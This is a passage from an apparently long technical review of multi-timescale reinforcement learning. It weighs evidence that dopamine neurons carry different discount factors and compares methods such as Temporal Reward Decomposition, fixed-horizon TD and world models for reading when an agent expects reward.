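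| Neuron's discount factor | Shared value | 4 s left | 2 s left | 1 s left | 0.5 s left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Exponential | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.56 | Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Exponential | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| 0.56 | Hyperbolic | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

A neuron with a high discount factor ramps up and one with a low discount factor ramps down. With a value function that isn't exponential, a neuron in between can dip slightly and then rise, as some of the recorded neurons did. (In the last row, the error goes from −0.076 to −0.082 before it climbs.)

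Masset and colleagues fitted this model to all 90 neurons at once. The shared value function could take any shape, and each neuron had its own gain, baseline and discount factor. The best-fitting value function curved upwards towards the reward, and the model reproduced the rising, falling and mixed ramps. The discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

Other experiments support the view that ramps are prediction errors, but also show that ramps depend on more than a neuron's discount factor. Farrell, Lak and Saleem (2022), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, had mice run through a virtual corridor and lick in an unmarked reward zone. The ramp in the neurons' combined activity became steeper over training and was steeper on trials in which the mouse licked in the right place. A learning model in which the mouse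 has to infer its position produced TD errors with similar ramps. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that ramps appeared when the gaps between trials were short but not when they were long. In the data of Masset and colleagues, a neuron's fitted discount factor had a correlation of 0.81 with the slope of its ramp. If training or the gap between trials changes that slope, the fitted discount factor may change even if the neuron's actual one has not.

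### One shared value or many

The two analyses make conflicting assumptions. Decoding requires each neuron to respond to a value learned with its own discount factor, while the ramp model gives all neurons the same value. If all neurons shared a single value for each odour in the odour task, the relative responses to the four odours would be the same in every neuron. These responses differed widely between neurons, which is good evidence against completely shared values.

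Masset and colleagues therefore fitted an alternative model of the ramps, in which each neuron has a separate value but all the neurons share an estimate of when the reward will come. This estimate is vague at first and becomes more precise as the mouse sees the end of the corridor get closer. The new visual information keeps changing the values in ways that discounting alone does not predict, so some prediction error remains at every moment. The discount factors from the two models covered different ranges, but their correlation was 0.93, so the order of the neurons from low to high discount factors is more reliable than the discount factors themselves.

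As a compromise, they simulated the same 10% mixing of values as in their artificial agents. This mixing was enough to produce ramps, and a regularised inverse still recovered rewards at 5, 10, 15 and 30 steps. They chose the 10% for the simulation rather than estimating it from the recordings, so how much the values mix in a real brain remains unknown.

Harkin (2026), in *Multi-timescale reward prediction learning dynamics with entangled connectivity*, points out that fully separate values would require biologically unrealistic one-to-one connections between groups of dopamine neurons and groups of neurons in the striatum, where dopamine is thought to adjust values. In Harkin's simulations, the predictions of one minimal network without such connections grew without limit. Another network, in which each group connected most strongly to its nearest counterparts, eventually learned valid predictions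 at several horizons, but each was a weighted mixture of the others. An observer who knew the weights could still invert these mixtures if they did not blend the horizons too thoroughly. If the weights were unknown, fitting a pure exponential to each neuron would give the wrong matrix.

### The same neurons in both tasks

Forty-three neurons were recorded in both tasks on the same day. Their discount factors estimated from the odours and from the ramps had a rank correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0013). The correlation averaged 0.34 across pairs of estimates from random splits of the trials. Neurons that responded even to odours that signalled long delays thus tended to ramp up on the track.

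This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because the two estimates come from very different signals, one a brief response to a smell and the other a slow change over several seconds. Masset and colleagues suggest that the discount factor, or at least a neuron's rank, is a property of the cell. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the two halves of the odour task agreed too well for noise in that task to explain all of it. Either the estimates from the ramps are much less reliable, or a neuron's discount factor partly depends on the task.

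The correlation also helps with a circularity in the decoding. The researchers had to supply the delay after each odour to fit a neuron's discount factor, so if the fitted curves are accurate and differ between neurons, inverting responses to the same four odours is bound to return roughly those delays. Splitting the trials keeps chance fluctuations from improving the decoding, but both halves contain the same odours and delays. A stricter test would leave one odour out of the fit and then decode its delay. This is barely feasible with four delays, because a curve with three parameters would pass exactly through the three remaining points.

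Masset and colleagues instead built L from the discount factors they had estimated on the virtual track and applied it to the odour responses. Decoding was again better than with shuffled neurons at 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds, but not at 0.6, where the p-value was 1. Because these discount factors were estimated without the odour responses, the success at the three longer delays is not circular in the same way. This only partly answers the concern, because the calculation still needs each neuron's baseline in the odour task, and the published comparison is with shuffled neurons, not with a single discount factor.

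### What a mouse could read from its own neurons

Kim and colleagues recorded at most four neurons at once, so their population of 50 combines averages from eight mice and 36 sessions. Nobody decoded an expected delay from a single trial, so the recordings don't show how precisely one mouse's neurons indicate the delay when it smells an odour. A brain has many more dopamine neurons to average over, though they may share some noise.

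All four odours predicted a single reward, and the analysis does not appear to have varied its size, so differences in discounting are hard to tell from differences in how neurons respond to value. If every neuron had a discount factor of 0.56, but some fired in proportion to the square root of the discounted reward and others in proportion to its square, their responses would fall with delay exactly as if their discount factors were 0.75 and 0.31. Inversion would still return the right delay for each odour, since it only requires each neuron to follow its own exponential curve. An earlier paper from Uchida's laboratory reported that dopamine neurons share a common response function, which counts against the explanation that they differ in how they respond to value. An odour that predicts two rewards would provide a direct test. If the neurons have different discount factors, each neuron's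 response to that odour should equal the sum of its responses to odours that predict each reward alone, after subtracting the baseline from each response.

In a University of Geneva press release (2025), Alexandre Pouget, who led the work, says that the ventral tegmental area, where the recorded neurons lie, represents each reward separately and with the precise moment at which it is expected. This claim goes beyond what these data show. No trial in either task had two rewards, and locating one reward is much easier than resolving two that overlap in the same set of values. The decoder also had to distinguish only delays that differ by a factor of 2.5 or more.

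The mice's behaviour does not show whether they use this information. Masset and colleagues calculated a behavioural discount factor from how much a mouse licked in the first 0.6 seconds after each odour. In the two mice with enough recorded neurons, it did not correlate significantly with the discount factors of neurons recorded in the same sessions (correlations of −0.29 and −0.03). Licking on the virtual track did not vary with the neural discount factors either. Differences in licking are therefore unlikely to have caused the spread of discount factors among neurons. These results are only weak evidence that the neurons' discount factors have no effect on behaviour, because a mouse's patience presumably depends on its whole population of dopamine neurons, and each session sampled at most four.

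Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) made the recordings and analysis code public in *Data and code for 'Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain'*. Other researchers can use them to check the effect of the scaling in step 3, or to compare discount factors from the virtual track with a single discount factor, without recording from another mouse.

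## Do other recordings support a range of discounts in the brain?

Masset and colleagues found evidence for a spread of discount factors among dopamine neurons in the recordings they analysed. Sousa and colleagues also found one, in mice at another institute, and the two papers appeared together in *Nature*. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), the groups coordinated their work but used different animals, tasks and models.

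### A map of reward time and size

*Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes the model and the experiment. In the model, called time-magnitude reinforcement learning, each unit has its own discount factor, as in a bank of values, and its own degree of optimism, which is how strongly it reacts to positive TD errors compared with negative ones.

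Optimism makes a unit's value depend on risk. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 0. A unit that moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative one of the same size settles at the value V where its upward and downward moves balance. Leaving out the delay, 3 × (2 − V) = V, so V is 1.5. The table shows the values if the reward is 3 seconds away, with discount factors per second.

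| Reaction to positive errors, relative to negative ones | Certain reward of 1, γ = 0.9 | Even chance of 2 or nothing, γ = 0.9 | Certain reward of 1, γ = 0.7 | Even chance of 2 or nothing, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Equal | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three times | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A bank of average values contains only the middle row, so it can't distinguish the certain reward from the gamble. The Laplace code separates them with reward thresholds, while this model uses optimism. But the model's units, like those of Dabney and colleagues, can't learn alone, and Sousa leaves open whether dopamine neurons have the same limitation.

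In the experiment, six mice learned to associate five odours with water. Four odours predicted 4.5 microlitres, after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. The fifth predicted water after 3 seconds, in an amount that varied from 1 to 8 microlitres and also averaged 4.5. The analysis covered 43 dopamine neurons.

To decode the time of the reward, Sousa fitted a discount factor to each neuron's responses to the first four odours and inverted the resulting matrix of discount weights, much as Masset and colleagues did. Decoding the size also required each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water at which its response to the water changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. Optimistic neurons have high reversal points. After correcting for discounting, Sousa found that these neurons also tended to respond more strongly to the fifth odour, so information about the possible amounts was present before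 any water arrived.

The cue responses were all measured in a 450-millisecond window that began 200 milliseconds after the odour. Before that, most neurons responded the same way whatever the size or delay of the reward, probably to the sound of the odour valve. But a single mouse could not have produced the map from one such window. The decoder combined averages over many trials from 21 sessions, none with more than six identified neurons, and 29 of the 43 neurons came from two of the mice.

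The decoded map's close resemblance to the true times and amounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sousa chose the amount of smoothing to make the decoded times match the true ones. That choice partly explains why the peaks are sharp. The map was also made by multiplying separate results for time and size, which was correct in this task because the two were independent within each odour. For an odour that predicted either a small reward soon or a large one later, the same calculation would also show a large reward soon and a small one later, which never occur.

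### How reliable the discount factors are

Sousa repeatedly split each neuron's trials into two random halves and estimated the discount factor from each. The two estimates agreed closely, with a regression slope between 0.98 and 1.02, so trial-to-trial noise does not explain the spread in discount factors across neurons. An analysis of variance also found large differences between neurons, but its tiny p-value is meaningless because it treated 1,000 resamples of each neuron's trials as separate observations.

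Five neurons had discount factors reliably above 1, meaning they fired more for later rewards. Three of them came from recordings without the 0-second odour. When Sousa and colleagues filled in the zero-delay response with the neurons' response to water that arrived after 6 seconds, the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1, so an estimate can depend heavily on a single delay.

The average discount factor is less certain than the spread, since it was about 0.9 per second in Sousa's study but 0.56 in the recordings of Masset and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because Masset and colleagues fitted curves with a constant term for firing that does not depend on delay, and Sousa did not. Suppose a neuron's response is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.56^d, where d is the delay in seconds. Fitting a curve without the constant to the four delays in Sousa's task gives a discount factor of about 0.79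 instead of 0.56.

The discount factors may also change with the task. In the time-magnitude model, each unit lengthens its horizon when a reward comes later than the current horizon and shortens it when a reward comes earlier. A unit that weights both kinds of error equally ends up with a horizon equal to the average delay. With equally common delays of 0, 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, that horizon is 2.6 seconds, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.68. Removing only the 6-second delay lowers the discount factor to 0.51, and removing only the 0-second delay raises it to 0.75.

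Sousa and colleagues tested this by dropping one of these two odours near the end of each session. The neurons' discount factors fell by between 0.007 and 0.34 (95% confidence interval) when they dropped the one with the longest delay, but did not change significantly (−0.07 to 0.22) when they dropped the one with the shortest. In the Champalimaud Foundation's article, the co-author Daniel McNamee says that neurons become more sensitive to distant rewards when rewards are usually delayed, but the test found no significant effect in that direction. The expected change was smaller there, so the experiment may have had too few neurons to detect it.

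If discount factors do adapt within a session, an observer has to keep measuring them. In the example above, an observer who still assumed a discount factor of 0.68 after it had fallen to 0.51 would estimate that a reward 3 seconds away was about 5 seconds away. Masset and colleagues suggest that the discount factor is a property of the cell. The two findings are compatible if neurons keep their rank while their discount factors shift together. Adaptation does not explain why the two studies found different averages, though, because the study with the lower discount factors used longer delays.

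### Three regions of the striatum

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in rats rather than the firing of single neurons. They recorded through optical fibres in three parts of the striatum, using a sensor that fluoresces when it binds dopamine. Researchers often associate the dorsolateral part with movement, the dorsomedial part with cognition and the ventral part with motivation.

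To measure discounting, Mohebi and colleagues trained five rats on tones that predicted a possible food pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. An unannounced pellet served as the zero-delay condition. In the ventral striatum, the tone for the 0.6-second delay triggered almost as much dopamine release as the unannounced pellet, but in the dorsolateral striatum it triggered much less. Discount curves fitted to these responses, both exponential and hyperbolic, were steepest in the dorsolateral striatum and shallowest in the ventral striatum.

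A second task measured how far back each region tracked past rewards. Rats poked their noses into ports whose chance of giving a reward shifted between 10% and 90%, and the dopamine response to a reward was smaller when rewards had recently been frequent. The span of past rewards that best predicted this reduction was again shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum. As Mohebi and colleagues acknowledge, the learning rate sets this span in TD learning, not the discount factor, so the result supports a difference in tempo between regions but does not measure discounting.

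The order of the regions is better established than the lengths of their horizons. Medical Xpress (2024) described the horizons as a fraction of a second, tens of seconds and hundreds of seconds. The delay task could not have measured a horizon of hundreds of seconds, because with a horizon of 300 seconds, a reward loses only 4% of its value over 12 seconds. In a separate simulation, Mohebi and colleagues set the horizons to 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds and reproduced how the regions responded to tones that signalled different chances of reward. Such horizons could therefore explain those responses, but other horizons might too.

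Earlier recordings in monkeys fit the same order. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the lower, inner part of the midbrain whose responses fitted a discount factor of 0.66, and one in the upper, outer part that responded only to the immediate reward (γ = 0). The monkeys earned several rewards over successive trials, so these discount factors cannot be converted into rates per second. The inner part of the midbrain is mainly connected to the ventral striatum and the outer part to the dorsal striatum.

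Two other results suggest the opposite pattern. Mohebi and colleagues note that brain imaging by Tanaka and colleagues (2004) had suggested especially rapid discounting in the ventral striatum. Campbell and colleagues estimated discount factors in mice by stimulating neurons in all three regions. Their estimates were closer to 1 for the two dorsal regions than for the ventral one, but the differences were not significant. The rat study is the most direct test of the three because it varied the delay to reward and recorded dopamine in each region. But it used few animals, and its statistical analysis treats repeated sessions from the same rats as separate observations.

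### Exponential or hyperbolic curves in single neurons

Kobayashi and Schultz reported in 2008 that dopamine neurons' responses fall hyperbolically with delay, while Masset and colleagues found that exponential curves fit slightly better. The difference matters because ordinary TD learning with a fixed discount factor always leads to exponential discounting. A single neuron that discounts hyperbolically must either combine several values or have learned its value in some other way.

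Masset and colleagues suggest that surprise inflated the zero-delay response in the earlier study. For example, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 per second should respond to rewards after 0, 2, 4 and 8 seconds with 1, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.17, a loss of 36% every 2 seconds. If surprise raises the first response to 1.5, the loss over the first 2 seconds becomes 57%, while the later losses stay at 36%. This steep drop followed by a slower decline looks like a hyperbolic curve. The task Masset and colleagues used avoided the problem because it had no unannounced rewards.

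This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by measuring the same neurons in both kinds of zero-delay condition. Sousa's experiment doesn't help because its analysis assumed exponential curves. The water in its 0-second condition also arrived as the odour began, so the response measured there includes the neurons' response to the water.

Mohebi and colleagues used unannounced pellets for the zero-delay condition, so the same objection applies to their discount curves. If the dorsolateral striatum responds especially strongly to a sudden pellet, it will appear to discount steeply. Their measurements also can't settle the dispute about single neurons, because each fibre measures dopamine released by many neurons, and a mixture of exponential curves can look hyperbolic.

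### Other explanations for the variety

Neurons might share the same discount factor per state but differ in how quickly their inputs change. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that a region whose activity moves rapidly from one state to the next would discount faster, even with the same factor per state. For example, a factor of 0.9 per state amounts to 0.35 per second in a region that passes through ten states per second, and 0.9 per second in a region that passes through one. Sousa also considers it possible that different circuits receive inputs with different timescales. An observer could still decode delays from such neurons, but would have to recalibrate the decoding for any task in which the states change at a different pace.

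Some of the variety in discounting may reflect the animal's behaviour rather than the timing of reward. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that individual dopamine neurons combine information about reward and behaviour. If mice move more after an odour that promises water soon, a neuron that responds to movement will seem to discount delayed rewards.

Campbell and colleagues propose that the wiring between the striatum and the dopamine neurons sets the discount factor. When they used stimulation to switch on a value-like signal and hold it steady, dopamine neurons briefly fired more and then stayed below their normal rate. Discounting predicts this because the TD error is negative when value is constant and there is no reward. If the circuit measured only changes in value, firing would return to normal. The estimated discount factor therefore depends on the balance between the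 early excitation and the later inhibition.

The circuit also affects how dopamine neurons respond to natural rewards. When Campbell and colleagues silenced part of the nucleus accumbens (in the ventral striatum) with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the predicted water. Their response to unexpected water did not change. These results are consistent with the neurons losing the value they normally subtract from the reward. Different balances of excitation and inhibition could give neurons different discount factors, but the researchers have not yet compared this balance with how the same neurons respond to delayed rewards.

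Separate discount factors don't guarantee separate values. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025) describes dopamine neurons that each reach a wide area, so an error computed for one horizon may also change values at others. In Harkin's simulations, this kind of loose wiring mixed the horizons together. It also made the network learn broad differences between horizons at a different rate from fine ones, and some predictions overshot and oscillated before settling. A delay decoded during this period could be badly wrong, because reading times from half-learned values requires the same learning rate at every discount factor.

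A more basic objection is that dopamine may not carry a TD error. Namboodiri proposes instead that dopamine signals causal links. On that account, a weaker response to an odour that predicts later water could mean that the mouse has linked the odour and the water less strongly. The circuit experiment does not rule this out, because Namboodiri's account, as Mesa describes it, also involves comparing the value of the current state with that of the previous one.

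Decoding a single delay works even if the TD account is wrong, as long as the neurons' responses fall with delay at different rates. The TD account matters for sequences of rewards, because it predicts that a neuron's response to an odour is a discounted sum over all the rewards. If the responses are not such sums, there is no reason to expect the matrix of discount weights to work for more than one reward.

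### Whether the brain uses the timing

Nobody has shown that the brain decodes reward times from these neurons or acts on the result. The closest evidence is that when Sousa divided the trials into two groups by how early the mice began to lick, the times decoded from the dopamine responses shifted in the same direction. The mice's pupils changed with how much water the variable odour had recently brought. The decoded amount also changed with this history, but the decoded time did not, which suggests that amount and time can vary separately in the map.

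These correlations would also appear if another part of the brain estimated when the water was coming and influenced both licking and dopamine. Sousa suspects that the dopamine responses derive from values elsewhere in the brain that guide behaviour more directly. A mouse that knew only the average delay could also time its licking, so the results don't show that mice use the whole distribution.

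Simulations show why a map of reward times and sizes would be useful. Sousa had an artificial mouse choose between two food patches, one that always gave 2.5 and another that gave either 1 or 4. If 1 and 4 are equally likely, both patches average 2.5. When the mouse became hungry, the simulation squared the value of every reward, which made the certain patch worth 6.25 and the variable one worth 8.5 on average. An agent with the map could change its choice at once, while an agent with ordinary TD values had to learn again. The agent with the map could also give less weight to late rewards when little time was left to forage before dawn.

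To use the map, later brain areas would need information, possibly learned, about how each neuron responds to reward delay and size. Sousa suggests that neurons may be arranged by these properties, so that their position provides this information. Alternatively, no area may assemble the map, and each circuit may act on its own time horizon. Sousa proposes recording dopamine neurons while animals choose between rewards that differ in both delay and risk, to see whether errors in the decoded map predict unusual choices. A stronger test would be to alter the activity of neurons with particular discount factors and check whether the animal then acts as if the reward will come earlier or later.

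## Is it better to predict each future reward directly?

Inversion is unnecessary if the agent outputs the expected reward at each future step. Towers and colleagues train agents to do this with Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). They introduce it with a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 after four steps. If it flies down, it collects a coin worth 1 after each of the first four steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which do not show when the rewards arrive.

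A second discount factor would help only in part. At 0.99 the values are 3.84 and 3.90, and the two-value formula correctly gives a reward of 4 after 4 steps for flying up. For flying down, it gives a reward of 4 after 2.5 steps, although there are four separate rewards. A TRD network lists the rewards instead:

| Path | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
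| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The network has N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N are the expected rewards at steps t = 0 to N − 1, each multiplied by γ^t, and the last is the discounted sum of all later rewards. They add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can choose actions as before.

### Learning by shifting

A reward t steps away from the current state is t − 1 steps away from the next state, so the target for the output at step t is γ times the next state's output for step t − 1. The first output's target is the reward the agent just received, and the last output's target is γ times the sum of the next state's last two outputs. One step down the lower path, the drone's correct outputs are 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. Shifting them by one place and multiplying by 0.95 gives the second row of the table.

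The loss compares each output with its own target. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the outputs did not produce the right list of rewards, which makes sense because many lists have the same sum. All the outputs also take their targets from the same next action, the one with the highest sum, so they describe a single policy, whereas the heads of a bank trained by Q-learning may describe different policies.

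Each output can cover a group of w steps, so the network reaches further ahead without more outputs. With groups of two, the outputs for the lower path become 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. N outputs then cover N × w steps, but they no longer show when a reward arrives within its group.

### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues started from published Atari agents. A new network with TRD outputs first learned from a million recorded steps and then from 4 million steps of its own play, with a penalty for choosing differently from the original agent. With N = 25 and no grouping, the scores were:

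| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The higher scores are no evidence that TRD improves play, because these are single training runs and the new agents had extra training, but they suggest that TRD does little harm. Training ran about 10% slower. The summed outputs came close to the original agent's action values, but this does not test whether the individual reward predictions are right.

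The retrained network is a new agent that resembles the old one, and its predictions are not the old agent's. In one respect they are more informative than a bank's extra heads, because the agent adds them up to choose its actions. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, argues for building such outputs into an agent because it is hard to confirm that information extracted afterwards reflects how the agent decides. But only the sum affects the choice, so two different lists of predictions with the same sum lead to the same action.

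### Three kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a chart of the next 40 expected rewards. In one Space Invaders position, the chart has clear peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, a third peak spread over steps 23 and 24, and a fourth spread over steps 30 to 40. The agent can shoot only every so often, so rewards should come at regular intervals. Training clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and here each reward is either 0 or 1, so the chart's height at each step is the probability of a reward at that step. The agent is confident about its next two hits and much less sure when the fourth will come.

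Another kind of explanation shows which parts of the screen influence each prediction. In one Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. But in a position near the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

One can also subtract one action's list from another's. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between firing and doing nothing was a spike in one direction, then a spike in the other, then values near zero. If the agent does not fire now, it will probably fire soon and get the same reward a little later. This delay would barely change a single action value. At γ = 0.99, for example, getting the reward after 5 steps instead of 7 would make a difference of only 0.02.

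Such charts may still be hard for people to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Participants who saw a chart and a written summary of the TRD predictions were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 53.0% for videos of the agent in similar situations. They were right half the time when the goal was to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards, but about 30% of the time for the other three. Participants rated the TRD summaries the hardest to understand. The study didn't test whether people could use the timing of the rewards. Still, a chart recovered from a bank would presumably have done no better at helping them identify goals.

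### Totals over a fixed number of steps

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, describe an older route to the same predictions. Their agent learns the total discounted reward over the next h steps, for every h from 1 to some limit H. Writing V_h for this total, and setting V_0 to zero, the rule is

V_h(s) = E[r_0 + γ V_(h−1)(s′)].

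Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the reward at one step:

E[r_h] = (V_(h+1) − V_h) / γ^h.

On the drone's lower path, the totals are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52, and the differences between consecutive totals are the TRD outputs. If we subtract the learning rule for V_h from the rule for V_(h+1), the immediate reward cancels and TRD's shift remains. With a table of estimates, the same learning rate and the same starting values, the two methods make identical predictions.

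Fixed-horizon learning is more stable than ordinary TD learning. Ordinary TD learning updates a value estimate towards a target that contains the same estimate, so errors can feed back and grow without limit, especially when the data come from a different policy. In fixed-horizon learning, each total depends only on a shorter one, down to V_0, which is known exactly. De Asis and colleagues tested fixed-horizon learning on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem in which ordinary TD learning diverges, and their estimates consistently converged at a horizon of 100 steps. TRD's first N outputs have the same structure, but its last output depends on itself, as an ordinary value does.

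Subtraction works only if all the totals belong to one policy. When De Asis and colleagues use the method to choose actions, each horizon has its own best action. At the fork with branches (10, 0, 0) and (0, 50, −50), the best undiscounted totals over one, two and three steps are 10, 50 and 10. Subtracting them gives rewards of 10, 40 and −40, which match neither branch. In random grid worlds, De Asis and colleagues found that the best actions for short horizons differed most from the best action for the longest one, so this problem mainly affects the near future.

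*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* avoids this by fixing the policy before learning the totals for it. The agent drives a taxi that must deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, and each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions show a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they show the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at about step 18 or later.

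The paper compares the predicted probabilities with exact ones. For drop-offs after the policy's own actions, the root-mean-square error was 0.014, but the largest error averaged 0.12 over ten runs. For actions the policy would not choose, the largest error averaged 0.44. The root-mean-square error is small partly because most events have almost no chance at most steps, so a single bar in such a chart can still be badly wrong. Like any readout fitted afterwards, the predictions also show what the policy will bring about, which may differ from what the agent expected.

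### Rolling a world model forward

A world model is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It can forecast rewards through rollouts, in which the agent's policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the process repeats from the predicted state. Averaging many rollouts gives the expected reward at each step. Individual rollouts also show which rewards occur together, something neither a bank nor TRD can show.

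The drawback is that errors can build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that small errors in the predicted state can make the error in total reward grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a rollout may quadruple the error. The growth of errors also depends heavily on the network's design. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups, but stayed under control when the networks used layer normalisation, which keeps the activity in each layer within a standard range. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

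Some newer models avoid the chain. *World Models* (2026) describes one that generates the states and rewards of many future steps in a single pass, and reports that it performed 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated movement tasks. The model's reward predictions resemble TRD's, except that it generates possible futures instead of averages.

### How the methods compare

No published experiment appears to have used both a bank and per-step predictions to read when the same agent expects reward, so the table is based on how the methods work and on separate tests of each.

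| | Bank of values | TRD | Fixed-horizon TD | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per action to cover 100 steps | About 7 | 101 | 100 | One state and one reward, used 100 times |
| Detail at long delays | Coarse | Single steps | Single steps | Single steps |
| Effect of small errors | Inversion amplifies them greatly | Add up with delay | Add up with delay, and subtraction adds more | Can compound |
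| Work needed for an existing agent | None if it has a bank | Retraining | Training new predictors | Training a model, unless a simulator exists |
| Random timing | Looks like the blur from inversion | Visible as spread | Visible as spread | Visible, along with which rewards occur together |

The Space Invaders chart shows how large the difference in detail can be. Its third and fourth peaks are about 23.5 and 35 steps away, a ratio of 1.5. Given the resolution limits for inversion, separating two such rewards would require values accurate to about a millionth, unless one knew more about the rewards in advance.

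Random timing is just as hard to detect from a bank's values. A reward of 1 that always comes after 35 steps and one that is equally likely to come at any step from 30 to 40 have values that differ by at most about 0.002 at any discount factor. But per-step predictions would be 1 at step 35 for the first reward and 0.09 at each of the eleven steps for the second.

Direct predictions also have errors, which build up with each step ahead. If each prediction misses its average target by at most 0.001, then without discounting, the error for the reward 50 steps ahead can reach 0.051, because it builds up over 50 shifts. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors build up this way in one-step TD learning, whatever the training settings. But errors also build up this way in a bank's values, before anyone inverts them. With the same misses of 0.001, the value at γ = 0.99 can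 be off by 0.1.

Using several real rewards before relying on a prediction shortens the chain, and TRD's grouping has this effect. But the policy may not choose the same actions as those recorded. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the stretch of real rewards only through recorded actions that look at least as good as the alternatives.

A bank's clearest advantage is its small number of outputs. *Short-to-Long* (2026), for example, uses four discount factors to cover horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. But four values contain only four numbers' worth of information about the rewards, and an agent that predicts fixed-horizon totals can also manage with few outputs. De Asis and colleagues show that an agent which adds up n real rewards at a time needs only H/n totals. The horizon could also double each time, since the total for 2h steps is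 the sum of h real rewards and the discounted total for h steps from the state reached. Eight totals would then reach 128 steps, and subtracting one from the next would give the reward in bands such as steps 8 to 15 and 16 to 31. Like a bank, this method is precise for near rewards and coarse for distant ones, but it requires no inversion. Its drawback is noisier learning, because the longer totals depend on long stretches of real rewards under the policy in question.

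### From rewards to values and back

Per-step predictions can easily be turned into a bank of values by multiplying each predicted reward by γ^t and adding up the results. If no prediction is off by more than 0.01, each value is off by at most 0.01 times the effective horizon, so the error at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.1. In recovering rewards from values, however, an error of 0.01 in one of three values was enough to turn a recovered reward of 1 into −1.

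The predictions have to reach far enough into the future. De Asis and colleagues show that stopping after H steps leaves out at most γ^H of the largest possible value. Keeping this below 1% takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. TRD's last output accounts for the rewards after the cut-off, but only at the discount factor used in training. Within the first H steps, one can also weight the predicted rewards in any other way, such as by hyperbolic discounting or by ignoring everything before a certain step.

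One reason to prefer a bank is that a handful of discount factors can cover hundreds or thousands of steps in a task without an end. *Decoupling Time and Risk* makes a similar tradeoff. Its bank only approximates a general discount function. A calculation that works backwards from a final step can handle such a function exactly, but the bank still works when there is no final step.

A bank is also the better choice when the question is broad, such as whether most of the expected reward lies within 10 steps or beyond 100, or when the agent expects a single reward, because two accurate values are enough to locate it. Sometimes there is no alternative to a bank. Nobody can add outputs to a mouse's dopamine neurons, and retraining an artificial agent may change the expectation we want to read, as it would for the agent that still expects a reward in the emptied chest.
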